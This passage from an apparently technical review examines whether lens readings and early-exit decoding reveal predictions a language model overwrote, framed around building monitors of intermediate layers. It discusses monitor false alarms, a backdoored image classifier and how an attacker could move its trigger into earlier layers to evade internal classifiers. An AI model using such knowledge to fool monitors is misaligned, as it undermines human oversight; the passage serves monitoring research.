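They also imply that the common guesses were right fairly often. If 75% of first-layer guesses are common tokens and a fifth of those remain through the last layer, then that happens at about 15% of all positions. Common tokens are the final prediction at about 33% of positions, so nearly half of those predictions were already present at the first layer. After a word like "of", "the" is a good guess even without the rest of the sentence.

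Suppose a monitor raised an alarm whenever the first layer's guess differed from the output. At flip rates of 60% to 80%, a 500-token reply would set off 300 to 400 alarms. If one of those guesses was an answer the model had suppressed because it was false or harmful, more than 99% of the alarms would still be false. Reading a later layer would reduce the number, but even a 5% flip rate would produce 25 alarms per reply. These are rough estimates, because Gupta and colleagues had models continue encyclopedia text, and a monitor would mostly read replies from chat models. The flip rate also counts a change from "big" to "large" the same as a change from "failed" to "passed".

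### Do the common words come from the model or the lens?

A tuned lens could produce common words from a layer that contained no information at all. Suppose the best a lens could do was to output the same distribution $q$ for every input. Training minimises the average divergence from the model's final distribution $p_L$, which is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_L\,\|\,q)\big] = \text{constant} - \sum_v \mathbb{E}[p_L(v)]\,\log q(v).$$

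The minimum is at $q = \mathbb{E}[p_L]$, the model's average prediction. Common tokens rank highest in that average, so the lens's top prediction would be a common token at every position.

Gupta and colleagues ran two checks to rule this out. In one, they averaged each token's probability over many prompts, at each layer and at the output. The tuned lens's averages matched the output's, and they concluded that the lens wasn't giving common tokens too much weight. But the uninformative lens in the derivation would also pass this check, because it always predicts exactly those averages. The check shows that the tuned lens is well calibrated overall, but not that its guesses depend on the layer.

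In the other check, which is harder to dismiss, they retrained the lens with the weight of "the" in the training objective cut by a factor of 1,000, so that it counted about as much as a token ranked between 101 and 1,000. If the lens guessed "the" only because of its training, this should have mostly eliminated those guesses. Yet "the" was still the second most frequent guess in the early layers.

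That result favours the model as the source, but a bias in the lens could also explain why "the" still appears. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) found in *The Direction of Ignorance* that a single direction in the unembedding approximately encodes how common each token is. They fitted the logarithm of each token's frequency to the rows of the unembedding in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models of 0.4 billion to 405 billion parameters. Adding this direction to a vector raises the scores of common tokens together. Gupta and colleagues reduced the weight of "the" but left commas, "of" and "and" at full weight. A bias that the lens learned from those tokens could point partly along this direction and raise the score of "the" too.

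They also argue that a training artefact would appear at every layer, since every layer's lens is trained on the same objective, whereas common words dominate only the early layers. This isn't a strong argument, because a lens relies on its bias most where the layer provides little other information, so a trained bias would also show up mainly in early layers.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, the tuned lens's early advantage over the logit lens came entirely from its bias, which is the same for every input. This is direct evidence about the lens, but from a different model. Removing the bias from the lenses for Pythia and Llama would be a better test than reducing the weight of one token.

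The logit lens has no trained bias, but it can't settle the question either. Gupta and colleagues used it and found that most early guesses were rare tokens. Noise would also produce mostly rare tokens, because about 98% of a 50,000-token vocabulary lies outside the thousand most common tokens. But the logit lens also decoded "nt" after "is" in the first layer of Llama-2-7B, so at least some early guesses reflect common continuations that the model itself has learned.

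Models certainly do fall back on word frequency at the output. Liu and colleagues split the final vector $y$, just before the unembedding, into a part along the frequency direction $d$ and a remainder at right angles to it:

$$y = \lambda d + y_{\mathrm{context}}, \qquad p(w) \propto p_{\mathrm{freq}}(w)^{\lambda}\,L_{\mathrm{context}}(w).$$

Here $p_{\mathrm{freq}}(w)$ is approximately the token's share of ordinary text, and $L_{\mathrm{context}}(w)$ is the contribution of everything else. Word frequency counts in full when $\lambda$ is 1 and not at all when $\lambda$ is 0. In Llama-3.2-3B, $\lambda$ was lower for "In the Louvre, we can find the" than for the same sentence beginning with "In this world". Across 200 Wikipedia passages, $\lambda$ fell as the models read further. It stayed high when the researchers shuffled the tokens, and it rose again when they switched to another article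 partway through.

Changing $\lambda$ also changes what models write. Multiplying it by 0.65 in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct cut the model's errors on school mathematics problems by about 14%, raising its accuracy from 87.7% to about 89.5%. In one problem about sharing biscuits, a comma had ranked just above "invited", and the model left the host out of its count. With a lower $\lambda$, "invited" ranked first and the answer was correct. The best setting improved all nine models tested, but only two of the improvements were statistically significant, and choosing the best of several settings makes a positive result more likely.

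Liu and colleagues measured only the final vector, so their work makes it plausible, but does not show, that the first layers contain a frequency-based guess. The common words that appear there probably come partly from the model's knowledge of common continuations and partly from the lens. The difference matters little for a monitor, because a common word from either source contains almost no information about the reply.

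### Options before answers

The middle layers are more informative when a task allows only a few answers. Gupta and colleagues tested four such tasks, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with options A to D, and SST, in which the model labels film reviews as positive or negative. Each prompt contained four worked examples. They tracked the average rank of each option from layer to layer.

In roughly the first half of the network, the valid options rose from low in the vocabulary ranking to the top few places. In the second half, their order kept changing until one settled in first place. On MMLU, Pythia's top guess kept switching between letters, with some preference for A in the middle layers. On film reviews, "positive" led on average until the last layer. GPT2-XL, the smallest of the four models, had the most extreme preferences.

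A monitor could easily misread the trajectories for the film reviews. When the model labels a review "negative", a layer near the end may well decode to "positive". This is more likely a default guess than a favourable judgement the model later overruled, because "positive" is the top guess for reviews in general. An observer has to check the same layer on other prompts to tell which it is, since a guess that appears whatever the review contains is not evidence about this review.

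Gupta and colleagues confirmed the two stages by patching, without using a lens. They ran Pythia on a film review, copied the vector at the last position after a given layer, and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering an MMLU question. When they patched an early layer, the model still answered with a letter, but when they patched past a certain depth, it answered "positive" or "negative". Attention could still collect the right set of options from the rest of the prompt before that depth, but after it the vector at the last position already determined which kind of answer the model would give.

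The tuned lens located the same transition in three of the four models. The researchers placed it at the first layer where the valid options filled the top four places for MMLU or the top two for reviews. This estimate was too late in Llama3-8B, because invalid answers also ranked near the top. On a film review, "neutral" ranked high in the middle layers although it wasn't an allowed label, and on an exam question one of the letters sometimes appeared in lower case.

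The patching result is good evidence that the model fixes the set of possible answers before it chooses one. It is weaker evidence that the second half reasons between options, because the answers would also swap ranks if their scores were nearly tied and each layer added a small correction.

### Names and parts of speech

When an answer takes several tokens, the model needs the most layers to predict the first one. Gupta and colleagues asked factual questions, such as where the Statue of Liberty is, and recorded the earliest layer at which each token of the answer ("New York City") became the top prediction. They counted only the questions that the model answered correctly. In Pythia, which has 32 layers, the first token of a three-token answer became the top prediction at about layer 27 on average, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. A one-token answer did so at about layer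 15.

The later tokens probably appear at earlier layers because the tokens before them are already in the text. Once the model has written "New York", "City" is a likely continuation whatever the question was. When the models gave wrong answers, the later tokens still tended to appear at earlier layers than the first, but the first token of a long answer no longer needed more layers than a one-token answer. A monitor looking for a change of answer should focus on the first token of a name or fact, since most later tokens only complete it.

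Parts of speech differ in a similar way. In Pythia and Llama3-8B, determiners such as "the" first became the top prediction at about layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. At layer 10, the top prediction was almost twice as likely to match the output when the output was a function word or punctuation mark as when it was a content word.

Gupta and colleagues take this to mean that models use more layers for harder words. That is likely part of the explanation, but the same pattern would appear if the early layers predicted "the" almost everywhere, because "the" would then seem to arrive early whenever it turned out to be right. The researchers also recorded the last time each token entered the top places, and found similar differences. This excludes early predictions that were right by luck and then changed, but still counts any that stayed. The factual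 questions don't have this problem, because "York" isn't a default prediction.

### When a prediction settles

Saturation is the point after which the top guess no longer changes. The term comes from Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, who studied how MLPs change the ranking of tokens. If an MLP changes the order from "cow, cat, dog" to "dog, cat, goat", and "dog" stays first through the last layer, that is a saturation event. If an MLP moves "cow" from first place to fifth, that is an elimination event.

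Geva and colleagues found that most predictions settled before the last layer. In a sample of 2,000 examples, MLPs before the last layer caused 1,579 saturation events (points where a prediction settles) in a 24-layer GPT-2 model and 1,184 in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. The researchers read each layer with the model's own output matrix, as the logit lens does, so some predictions may have settled earlier than these readings suggest.

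They also examined how one guess displaces another. An MLP's output is a sum of fixed vectors $v_i$, each multiplied by a number $m_i$ that depends on the input. If $e_w$ is the row of the unembedding for token $w$, adding one of these vectors multiplies that token's probability, before rescaling, by

$$\exp(e_w \cdot m_i v_i).$$

A positive exponent promotes the token and a negative one demotes it. Geva and colleagues averaged the exponents over the ten largest vectors in each layer. In GPT-2, the average was 1.3 for tokens that won in saturation events and 0.1 for tokens that lost their place in elimination events. On average, the MLP hardly demoted the losing token. Some vectors demoted it and others promoted it, and it lost its place because its competitors gained more.

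Most of the replaced guesses in this experiment don't appear to be answers the model rejected. However, the analysis leaves out attention, and the head that suppresses "love" after "All's fair in love and" is an attention head.

In *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) extended saturation from the top guess to the tokens ranked below it. Second place, for example, saturates at the layer after which the second-ranked token stays the same. Using the logit lens on 60,000 tokens of news text, they found that the top five places in GPT2-XL's ranking tended to settle in order, from first to fifth. An image classifier showed the same tendency, and a speech recogniser showed it for the top three places. They excluded positions where the top guess settled in the last 15% of the layers.

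They propose that the model chooses the top token, then switches to the task of choosing the second, and continues down the list. To test this, they used two positions in the same passage where GPT2-XL predicted "artist". The guess settled at layer 25 in the first position and at layer 40 in the second. When they inserted the layer-25 vector from the first position into layer 26 at the second, "artist" settled there at once. Vectors from before the settling point almost never had this effect.

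A simpler explanation is that a vector taken after the settling point already ranks "artist" first, so inserting it puts "artist" first. The order of settling could also follow from how scores are spaced. In a long list of random scores drawn from a bell curve, the average gap between the $k$-th highest score and the next shrinks roughly as $1/k$, so a small update late in the network is more likely to rearrange the lower places than to change first place.

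An experiment by Lioubashevski and colleagues supports this reading. In an untrained GPT2-XL with random weights, the top four places also tended to settle in order. They take this as a sign that the mechanism is built into the architecture. But an untrained network hasn't learned which words are likely, so the ordering alone can't show that a trained network is choosing a second-best word.

When a lower-ranked token settles may still be useful to know, because a runner-up that has been stable for several layers is a more credible alternative than one that has just reached second place. When GPT2-XL's top prediction was wrong, its second-ranked token was the correct next word 32% of the time if it had settled at least seven layers before the output, and 17% of the time if it settled only in the last layer. Lioubashevski and colleagues warn that a tuned lens could hide such changes in ranking,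 because it is trained to match the final ranking.

How quickly a prediction settles also depends on the prompt. In *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, Kongmanee (2025) gave a model several documents and a question that only one of them answered. Kongmanee used the logit lens to count the layers between the one where the correct token first became the top prediction and the one where it stayed on top. The gap was longest, and the model made the most mistakes, when the relevant document was in the middle of the prompt. Even a correct answer can therefore appear, disappear and return, and a monitor would record this more often for long prompts.

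### Three regions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Larger models show a clearer division by depth. Gurnee and colleagues divide Claude Sonnet 4.5 into three regions. Up to about layer 38 on their 0–100 scale, the J-lens gives mostly noise. Between about layers 38 and 92, it gives concepts related to the text or the task, many of which appear in neither the prompt nor the next word. In the last few layers, it gives the next token. They call these regions sensory, workspace and motor, after a neuroscience theory in which a "global workspace" shares information between specialised parts of the brain.

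The boundaries fall in about the same places on several measurements. The J-lens almost never predicts the model's next token in the first region, does so slightly more often through the middle, and improves abruptly at the end. Its top word tends to persist from one position to the next in the middle region, as a topic or plan would, but not in the other two. The researchers also counted how many of the lens's word directions were active at once, compared with random directions, and found close to zero in the first region and about 25 in the middle.

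The middle layers represent concepts the model is using, while the last few represent the token it is about to write, so predictions read from them often differ even when the model has not revised an answer.

All of these measurements use the J-lens, which could itself be failing in the first region. Gurnee and colleagues therefore looked for the same boundary without it. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", followed by a country, and replaced the country's embedding with a mixture of two:

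$$e = (1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A.$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the input is simply country B, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is country A. They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, and varied $\alpha$ in small steps. At each layer they measured how far the vector had moved along the line from its pure-B state to its pure-A state. If $h(\alpha)$ is the vector at that layer, this share is

$$s(\alpha) = \frac{(h(\alpha)-h(0))\cdot(h(1)-h(0))}{\lVert h(1)-h(0)\rVert^2}.$$

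In the early layers, $s$ rose smoothly with $\alpha$, so a half-and-half input produced a vector about halfway between the two countries. From around layer 38, $s$ stayed near 0 until $\alpha$ reached a threshold, then jumped to nearly 1. At the threshold, the vectors for individual sentences mostly lay close to one country or the other. The model had settled on one interpretation about a third of the way through its layers, where the J-lens readings start to make sense.

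This is fairly good evidence that the boundary exists in the model and is not only an effect of the lens. However, the inputs are artificial, since no real token is half one country and half another. A word with two meanings, such as "bank", has a single embedding, and the model has to use context to determine which meaning applies.

The experiment also suggests that some choices will never appear as one guess replacing another. When the input was ambiguous, neither country ranked highly in the J-lens before about layer 38. By the time one did, the vector was already close to one side. An observer reading the layers in order would see the chosen country appear without first seeing the other.

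### Arithmetic in the middle layers

In the middle region, one reading can replace another because the model is calculating. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", and it correctly answered 49. The intermediate results are 21 and 42. All three numbers began to rise in the J-lens rankings early in the middle region. Then 21 ranked first at about layer 71, followed by 42 about eight layers later and 49 only in the final layers.

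To check that the model was using these numbers, the researchers changed them one at a time. To change 21, for example, they averaged the activations over many prompts where the first sum was 21 and over others where it was a different number, then added the difference to a single layer. Changing 21 altered the answer only around layer 71, changing 42 altered it around layer 79, and changing 49 altered it only in the last few layers. Each number affected the answer at about the depth where the lens first ranked it top.

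A related test on Sonnet 4.5 swapped J-lens directions. Replacing 42 with 63 made the model favour 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 strongly raised the probability of 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The same number led to different answers depending on which step it replaced, so the model was applying the remaining operations to it and not just copying it to the output. The lens also showed "doubled" before 42, and swapping "doubled" for "tripled" changed the answer to 70.

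Swapping the J-lens directions for 4 and 17 had almost no effect, even though the model must have added those numbers to get 21. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the first addition happens outside the representations that the J-lens can read.

A monitor that compared layer 75 with the output would correctly record that Opus had replaced 21 with 49. But 21 was an intermediate result, never a candidate answer. Opus replaced 21 because it had finished the next two steps.

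## What happens when a model is stopped early?

Early exit means producing the output from an intermediate layer and skipping the later layers. It turns a provisional prediction into the model's actual output, which a lens alone can't do. The J-lens ranked 21 first partway through Claude Opus 4.5, but that doesn't mean Opus would have answered 21 if it had stopped there.

Engineers developed early exit to save computation. If a model's prediction for an easy word has settled after 10 of its 32 layers, running the other 22 adds little. The results are also evidence about provisional predictions, but a major complication is that most of these models are trained to exit early, which changes what their intermediate layers contain.

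### How early exit works

An exit head turns the intermediate state into a score for every token. It can be a separate matrix trained for that layer, or the model's own unembedding, in which case the output is simply the logit lens's top guess. After each layer $\ell$, the program computes a confidence score $c_{\ell}$ and compares it with a threshold $\lambda$. The model stops at the first layer that reaches the threshold:

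$$\ell^* = \min\{\ell : c_{\ell} \ge \lambda\}, \qquad \text{output} = \arg\max_v\, p_{\ell^*}(v).$$

If no layer reaches it, the model runs to the end as usual.

A common confidence score is the gap between the two highest probabilities. If "Paris" has 0.90 and "Rome" has 0.04, stopping is probably safe, but if they have 0.48 and 0.45, the next layer could easily reverse their order. Some systems instead measure how much the most recent layer changed the residual stream, or train a small classifier to predict whether the current guess will match the final one.

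None of these scores measures whether a guess is true. *FlexEE* (Xie, Li and Kang, 2026) sets each layer's thresholds so that, on sample text, over 99% of the guesses that pass them match the model's final prediction. When the full model would be wrong, a model stopped early by this kind of rule usually makes the same mistake.

Exiting early also causes a problem for later tokens. At every layer, attention draws on keys and values from earlier positions, which the model normally stores in a KV cache. If the model stops at layer 10 at one position, that position has no keys or values for layers 11 to 32, and the next token may need them. Shen and Zou (2026), in *River-LLM*, compare four older remedies:

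- run the skipped layers later, when another token needs them;
- hide the position from attention in those layers;
- forbid each token from exiting later than the one before it;
- copy the layer-10 state upwards and let each skipped layer compute its keys and values from the copy.

All four methods reduce either speed or accuracy. With the copying and hiding methods, only the first early exit in a reply strictly shows what the unaltered model would have written, because the model computes later tokens with approximate or missing states.

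### Overthinking in image classifiers

Some of the first evidence that later layers can do harm came from image recognition. In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018) attached six small classifiers to each of several networks, at points between 15% and 90% of the total computation. To study existing networks, they froze the original weights and trained only the added classifiers. They use "overthinking" for any case where an internal classifier gives the correct label before the last layer.

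Overthinking is wasteful if the final label is also correct, because the remaining layers added nothing, and destructive if the final label is wrong. The full network was unnecessary for 95% of images in CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, and for 69% in Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 categories.

Destructive cases, where an earlier classifier was right but the final one was wrong, were less common but still frequent. The network VGG-16 labelled 59% of Tiny ImageNet images correctly, but at least one of its seven classifiers was right for 75%, so 16% of the images were destructive cases. Across the networks and datasets, such cases made up as much as half of all errors.

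These figures overstate how much an observer could recover. Seven guesses are more likely to include the right answer than one, and in practice an observer doesn't know which guess is right. Correct guesses that later disappeared had an average confidence of about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for other correct guesses, so a rule that selects guesses by confidence tends to miss them. With the original weights frozen, early exits raised VGG-16's accuracy from 58.6% to 60.4% at best, recovering less than 2 of the 16 points. Training the whole network together with its internal classifiers raised accuracy to 63.4%, but that produces a different network.

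Early exits worked much better against a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a network. Kaya and colleagues trained VGG-16 to label any CIFAR-10 image as a dog if it had a small white square in the corner. On images with the square, the fourth internal classifier was right 87% of the time, the sixth 38%, and the final classifier 12%. Stopping at the first prediction with confidence above 0.8 raised accuracy to 84%. This is close to what an overseer would hope for, since the network had the right answer until late layers replaced it. But the attacker in this experiment had no reason to fool the internal classifiers, and one who knew about them could probably train the trigger to act in earlier layers.

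Even when the model was not stopped early, disagreement between layers was a better warning of an error than low final confidence. Kaya and colleagues measured disagreement by adding up how far each internal classifier's probabilities were from the final ones. Only 5.5% of wrong predictions showed less disagreement than the average correct prediction, while 24% had higher final confidence than the average correct prediction.

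### A guarantee for generated text

Stopping early is harder with text than with images because one wrong token can change everything after it. In *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022) addressed this with a system called CALM. They used a version of T5 with an encoder that reads the prompt and an eight-layer decoder that writes the output. They trained every decoder layer to predict the next token.

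The first test used an oracle, an ideal rule that is given the final prediction in advance and stops at the first layer whose prediction matches it. On news summaries, the oracle used an average of 1.53 decoder layers per token. The summaries scored 38.24 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with human-written summaries, compared with 38.32 for the full model.

This result is much more optimistic than an ordinary language model would give, because CALM's encoder had already processed the whole article at full depth and training had prepared the decoder layers for early exit. Copying the state up to the skipped layers worked well, but copying the already computed keys and values instead lowered the score to 23.02, presumably because each layer needs them in its own format.

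Without an oracle, CALM limits how far its text may differ from the full model's. Let $D$ be a difference between two texts, scaled from 0 to 1. The guarantee is

$$\Pr\big(\mathbb{E}[D(Y_{\mathrm{early}},Y_{\mathrm{full}})] \le \delta\big) \ge 1-\epsilon,$$

where the user chooses the tolerance $\delta$, and $\epsilon$ was 0.05 in the experiments. CALM starts with a strict confidence threshold and lowers it in steps until a statistical test fails. In the simplest version of the test, with $n$ sample prompts and an average observed difference $\hat{E}$, a threshold passes if

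$$e^{-2n\,(\max(0,\;\delta-\hat{E}))^2} \le \epsilon.$$

With 1,000 prompts and a tolerance of 0.10, an observed difference of 0.05 gives a p-value of 0.007 and passes. A difference of 0.07 gives a p-value of 0.17 and fails, because it isn't far enough below the tolerance to rule out luck.

At a tolerance of 0.10, using the gap between the top two probabilities as its confidence measure, CALM needed 5.73 of the eight decoder layers for summaries, 3.35 for translation and 1.65 for answering questions about a passage. This measure used fewer layers than the other two confidence measures in all three tasks. The guarantee covers only the average over prompts like those in the sample. If stopping early changed a single word in a 200-word report from "failed" to "passed", $D$ would barely change.

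### Ordinary models and models trained to exit

*LayerSkip* (Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) decoded a prediction from every layer of an ordinary Llama 1 7B as it completed a short Python function. On average, a token needed 23.45 of the 32 layers, so even a perfect rule for when to stop would have saved only about a quarter of the computation. The token "range" was the top guess as early as layer 7, lost first place between layers 22 and 26, and then regained it.

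LayerSkip changes the training to make earlier exits possible. It randomly skips layers during training, later ones more often, so that the model relies on them less. It also trains the intermediate layers to predict the next token through the model's own unembedding. If $\mathcal{L}_{\ell}$ is the usual prediction loss computed from layer $\ell$, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} w_{\ell}\,\mathcal{L}_{\ell},$$

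with larger weights $w_{\ell}$ on later layers. The table compares Llama 2 7B before and after this extra training. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Test | Ordinary, layer 16 | LayerSkip, layer 16 | Ordinary, layer 32 | LayerSkip, layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia perplexity | 1,900 | 8.12 | 4.32 | 4.30 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 38.9% | 40.2% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
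| TriviaQA (open questions) | 0.6% | 11.8% | 58.5% | 56.8% |

When stopped halfway through its layers, the ordinary model did fairly well on multiple-choice questions but could hardly answer open ones. A multiple-choice question needs only one token, chosen from four, while an open answer may need several in a row from the whole vocabulary. When Elhoushi and colleagues stopped the ordinary model at layer 20 on a coding prompt, it wrote "bridge" over and over, whereas the LayerSkip version wrote recognisable Python.

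The word "bridge" was a real output of the shortened network, but it is most likely a decoding artefact, because the ordinary model's unembedding had never been trained on states from layer 20. It therefore doesn't show that the ordinary model was about to write "bridge". The Python is also a poor guide to the ordinary model, because LayerSkip trains layer 20 to represent the next token, which may otherwise happen only in later layers. Exit training would also penalise a middle layer that decoded to "spider" when the next token was "8", so it could make intermediate results harder to find.

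Longer training seems to make ordinary models less suited to early exit. Elhoushi and colleagues trained a small model on three different amounts of text. With more text, the last layer predicted better, but the middle layer predicted much worse unless they trained it for early exit. In Llama 3 8B, which Meta trained on far more text than Llama 2, the middle layer's perplexity on Wikipedia was 110,000, close to the roughly 128,000 that would result from guessing uniformly among the model's tokens.

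Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, tested several newer models that had not been trained to exit early. They used an oracle that stopped the model when a layer's scores were similar enough to the final scores. They set the threshold to skip as many layers as possible while keeping the loss of accuracy within 5%. On MMLU, the oracle skipped 4.7% of the layers in Llama 2 7B, 0.2% in Llama 3 8B, 0.1% in Qwen3-8B and none in Qwen2-7B.

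The top guess probably settles earlier than these figures suggest. The oracle compared scores for the whole vocabulary, and the leading token can be settled while thousands of irrelevant scores are still changing. The decline also wasn't uniform, since GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model from 2025, allowed more skipping than Llama 2. Wei and colleagues also found that early exit tended to work better in larger models and that instruction tuning made a model less suited to it. Since people mostly use tuned models, results from base models may overstate how soon a deployed model's output is readable.

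### Systems from 2025 and 2026

Recent systems save a moderate amount of computation. FlexEE starts from LayerSkip's trained models and exits only when both the top probability and the gap are high. In one setting, Llama 2 7B stopped at layer 22.8 on average, and its MMLU score fell only from 43.1% to 42.9%. However, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.32 to 6.42, so the exits made the model worse at predicting ordinary prose. The best speedup for this model was 1.27 times, or 3.16 times when half its weights had to be loaded from slower memory.

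*ADEPT* (Yoo, 2026) reports efficiency gains of up to 25% for generating text. River-LLM is 1.53 to 2.16 times faster than the full model on mathematics and coding, without training. But after an "exit", River-LLM sends the state through compressed copies of the remaining layers, which also fill in the missing keys and values. Its speed therefore shows that compressed approximations of the late layers work well, but gives little evidence about whether the intermediate state was ready to decode.

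### Drafting and checking

Self-speculative decoding avoids the loss of accuracy by treating the early output as a draft. The model drafts several tokens in a row, stopping at an early layer for each one. The full model then processes the drafted tokens together and makes its own prediction at each position. It keeps the drafts up to the first mismatch, substitutes its own token there, and discards the rest. This can be faster because the full model takes much less time to check several tokens together than to generate them one by one.

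*Vegas* (2026), a paper on a different way to produce drafts, gives an example that also applies here. The draft is "The cat sit". The full model predicts the same first two words but "sat" as the third, so the output is "The cat sat". The full model also predicted "on" as the word after "sit", but the program discards that prediction because it depended on the rejected word. The next draft starts after "sat".

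When the model samples its words at random, an exact match is too strict a test. Let $q$ be the draft's probability for a token and $p$ the full model's. The standard rule, as *Component-Aware Self-Speculative Decoding in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) gives it, accepts the token with probability

$$\min\left(1,\frac{p}{q}\right).$$

After a rejection, the program samples a replacement from the tokens that the full model gives more probability than the draft did. For example, the early layer might give "sit" 0.6 and "sat" 0.4, while the full model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The program accepts a drafted "sit" one time in three, so "sit" reaches the output with probability $0.6 \times 1/3 = 0.2$, the same as in the full model. The network's computation is the same whether the program accepts or rejects "sit".

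The next table shows acceptance rates that Elhoushi and colleagues measured in models with LayerSkip training, always choosing the top-ranked token.

| Model | Task | Exit layer | Drafts per round | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | News summaries (CNN/DM) | 8 of 32 | 12 | 68.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | News summaries (XSUM) | 8 of 32 | 12 | 54.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | Python functions | 8 of 32 | 6 | 67.1% |
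| Llama 2 13B | News summaries (CNN/DM) | 15 of 40 | 12 | 74.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | Python functions | 7 of 40 | 4 | 57.0% |
| Llama 1.5B | Converting requests to a fixed format | 6 of 24 | 8 | 76.0% |
| Llama 1.5B | Converting requests to a fixed format | 12 of 24 | 8 | About 97% |
| Llama 1.5B | Converting requests to a fixed format | 18 of 24 | 8 | 98.9% |

*HiSpec* (Kumar, Sanghavi and Das, 2025) found similar rates in other Llama models trained for early exit, where the first quarter of the layers produced up to 69% of tokens correctly.

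Acceptance rates depend on the length of the draft as well as on the layer. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PPSD*, derive the effect for a simple case in which each draft matches with probability $\alpha$ as long as everything before it was right. With $\gamma$ drafts per round, the share accepted is

$$\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha^{\gamma})}{(1-\alpha)\gamma}.$$

If $\alpha$, the chance that a drafted token matches the last layer's choice when the preceding text is right, is 0.9, the model accepts 77% of drafted tokens in rounds of four but 54% in rounds of twelve, because one mismatch discards everything after it. The 54.6% acceptance rate for XSUM could therefore mean that layer 8 agreed with the last layer about nine times in ten when the preceding text was right, so subtracting the acceptance rate from one does not give a flip rate.

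An early layer can produce poor summaries on its own despite high agreement with the full model on single tokens. When Llama 2 7B wrote whole CNN/DM summaries from layer 8 without correction, it scored 0.012 on ROUGE-2, another measure of overlap, compared with 0.078 when the full model checked the drafts.

### What a rejected draft shows

A rejected draft is better evidence than a lens reading in one respect, because the shortened model actually produced that token. When decoding always takes the top token, the rejection also shows that the remaining layers led to a different token, but not that they evaluated the draft. In the example, the full model predicts the third word from "The cat" alone. "Sit" is an input only at the next position, so it cannot influence the prediction that replaces it. A program outside the network compares "sit" with "sat".

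The same procedure works when a separate model writes the drafts. Abdellatif (2026, *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding*) used the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama to draft for Llama 2 7B. The larger model rejected many tokens, which may never have ranked highly in any of its own layers. In that experiment, the type of task predicted acceptance better than how far ahead the draft was, and the draft model's uncertainty predicted it only weakly. Chat had both the highest uncertainty and the highest acceptance rate.

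With self-drafting, the rejected token comes from the model's own intermediate state, but it could still be a default guess or one of two nearly tied candidates. An observer would need evidence that later layers lowered the token's score because of its content before calling it a rejected alternative.

### What the late layers add

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped layers one at a time to study what late layers do, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B on school mathematics problems. Skipping a layer in the first half of the network changed the computations of many later layers. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, and had hardly any effect on later tokens, apart from a few layers at the very top. Yet the late layers mattered about as much as the early ones for the token the model was currently predicting.

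The residual stream also changed around the middle of the network. Updates became smaller relative to the vector they were added to, and they switched from mostly cancelling that vector's contents to mostly strengthening them. The logit lens's readings began to approach the final distribution at about the same depth. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mainly refines the probabilities for the current token and doesn't compute results for other layers to build on. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) also reports under-used depth in Qwen 2.5 models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained to write out their reasoning.

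This helps explain why stopping early can fail even when late layers change the residual stream only slightly. A small update is enough to determine which of two close candidates ranks higher, or to move a concept into the format the unembedding can read. On this account, many late replacements adjust a ranking rather than reverse a decision.

This account doesn't fit every model. Csordás and colleagues found no sign that models used deeper layers for harder problems or questions with more steps, though they tested only 20 examples at each level of difficulty. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.5 was still calculating its sum well into the second half of the network, with 21 and 42 as intermediate results. Stopping it 75% of the way through the network would have cut off the last step.

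## What would show that an overwritten prediction was considered and rejected?

The table lists five tests that together would make a strong case that a model considered and rejected an overwritten prediction. A lens reading that disappears before the last layer isn't enough, because it doesn't show that the model could have given that answer or that later processing made the answer less likely because of its content. None of the experiments below passes all five tests.

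| Test | What a pass mainly rules out |
|---|---|
| The token appears more often than on matched control prompts, and with more than one lens | A decoding artefact |
| The token depends on this prompt and not on how common the word is | A default guess |
| The model says the token if it stops at that layer, or if researchers remove later components | A concept that the model represents but couldn't have given as its output |
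| Changing the token's representation changes what follows | A concept that is present but unused |
| A later component lowers this token in particular, and removing that component restores it | An intermediate result, or a candidate that merely scored lower than another |

### Controls for the lens and the word

One suspicious word is weak evidence, because there are so many places to look. Suppose a researcher reads the top ten tokens at 25 layers and 100 positions, which makes 25,000 entries. If 50 of the 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary would look alarming, a lens that listed tokens at random would produce about a dozen alarming entries. Real readings aren't random, but the researcher still needs to know how often the same words appear on comparable prompts.

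Those prompts should contain the same words. Gurnee and colleagues had Claude models copy an unrelated sentence while concentrating on something else, such as citrus fruits, and "orange" appeared in the J-lens readings of the copied text. The topic almost never appeared when the prompt left it out. But when the prompt mentioned the topic without telling the model to think about it, the topic appeared on most trials, nearly as often as when the model was told to concentrate on it. Using only a control prompt without the word would have greatly exaggerated the instruction's effect.

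Changing the lens is a separate check. *DANGERLENS* (2026), which looks for dangerous content inside safety-trained models, changes only the lens and keeps 800 prompts, the saved responses and the token positions fixed. Any new tokens then go through the same blinded relevance rating as the old ones.

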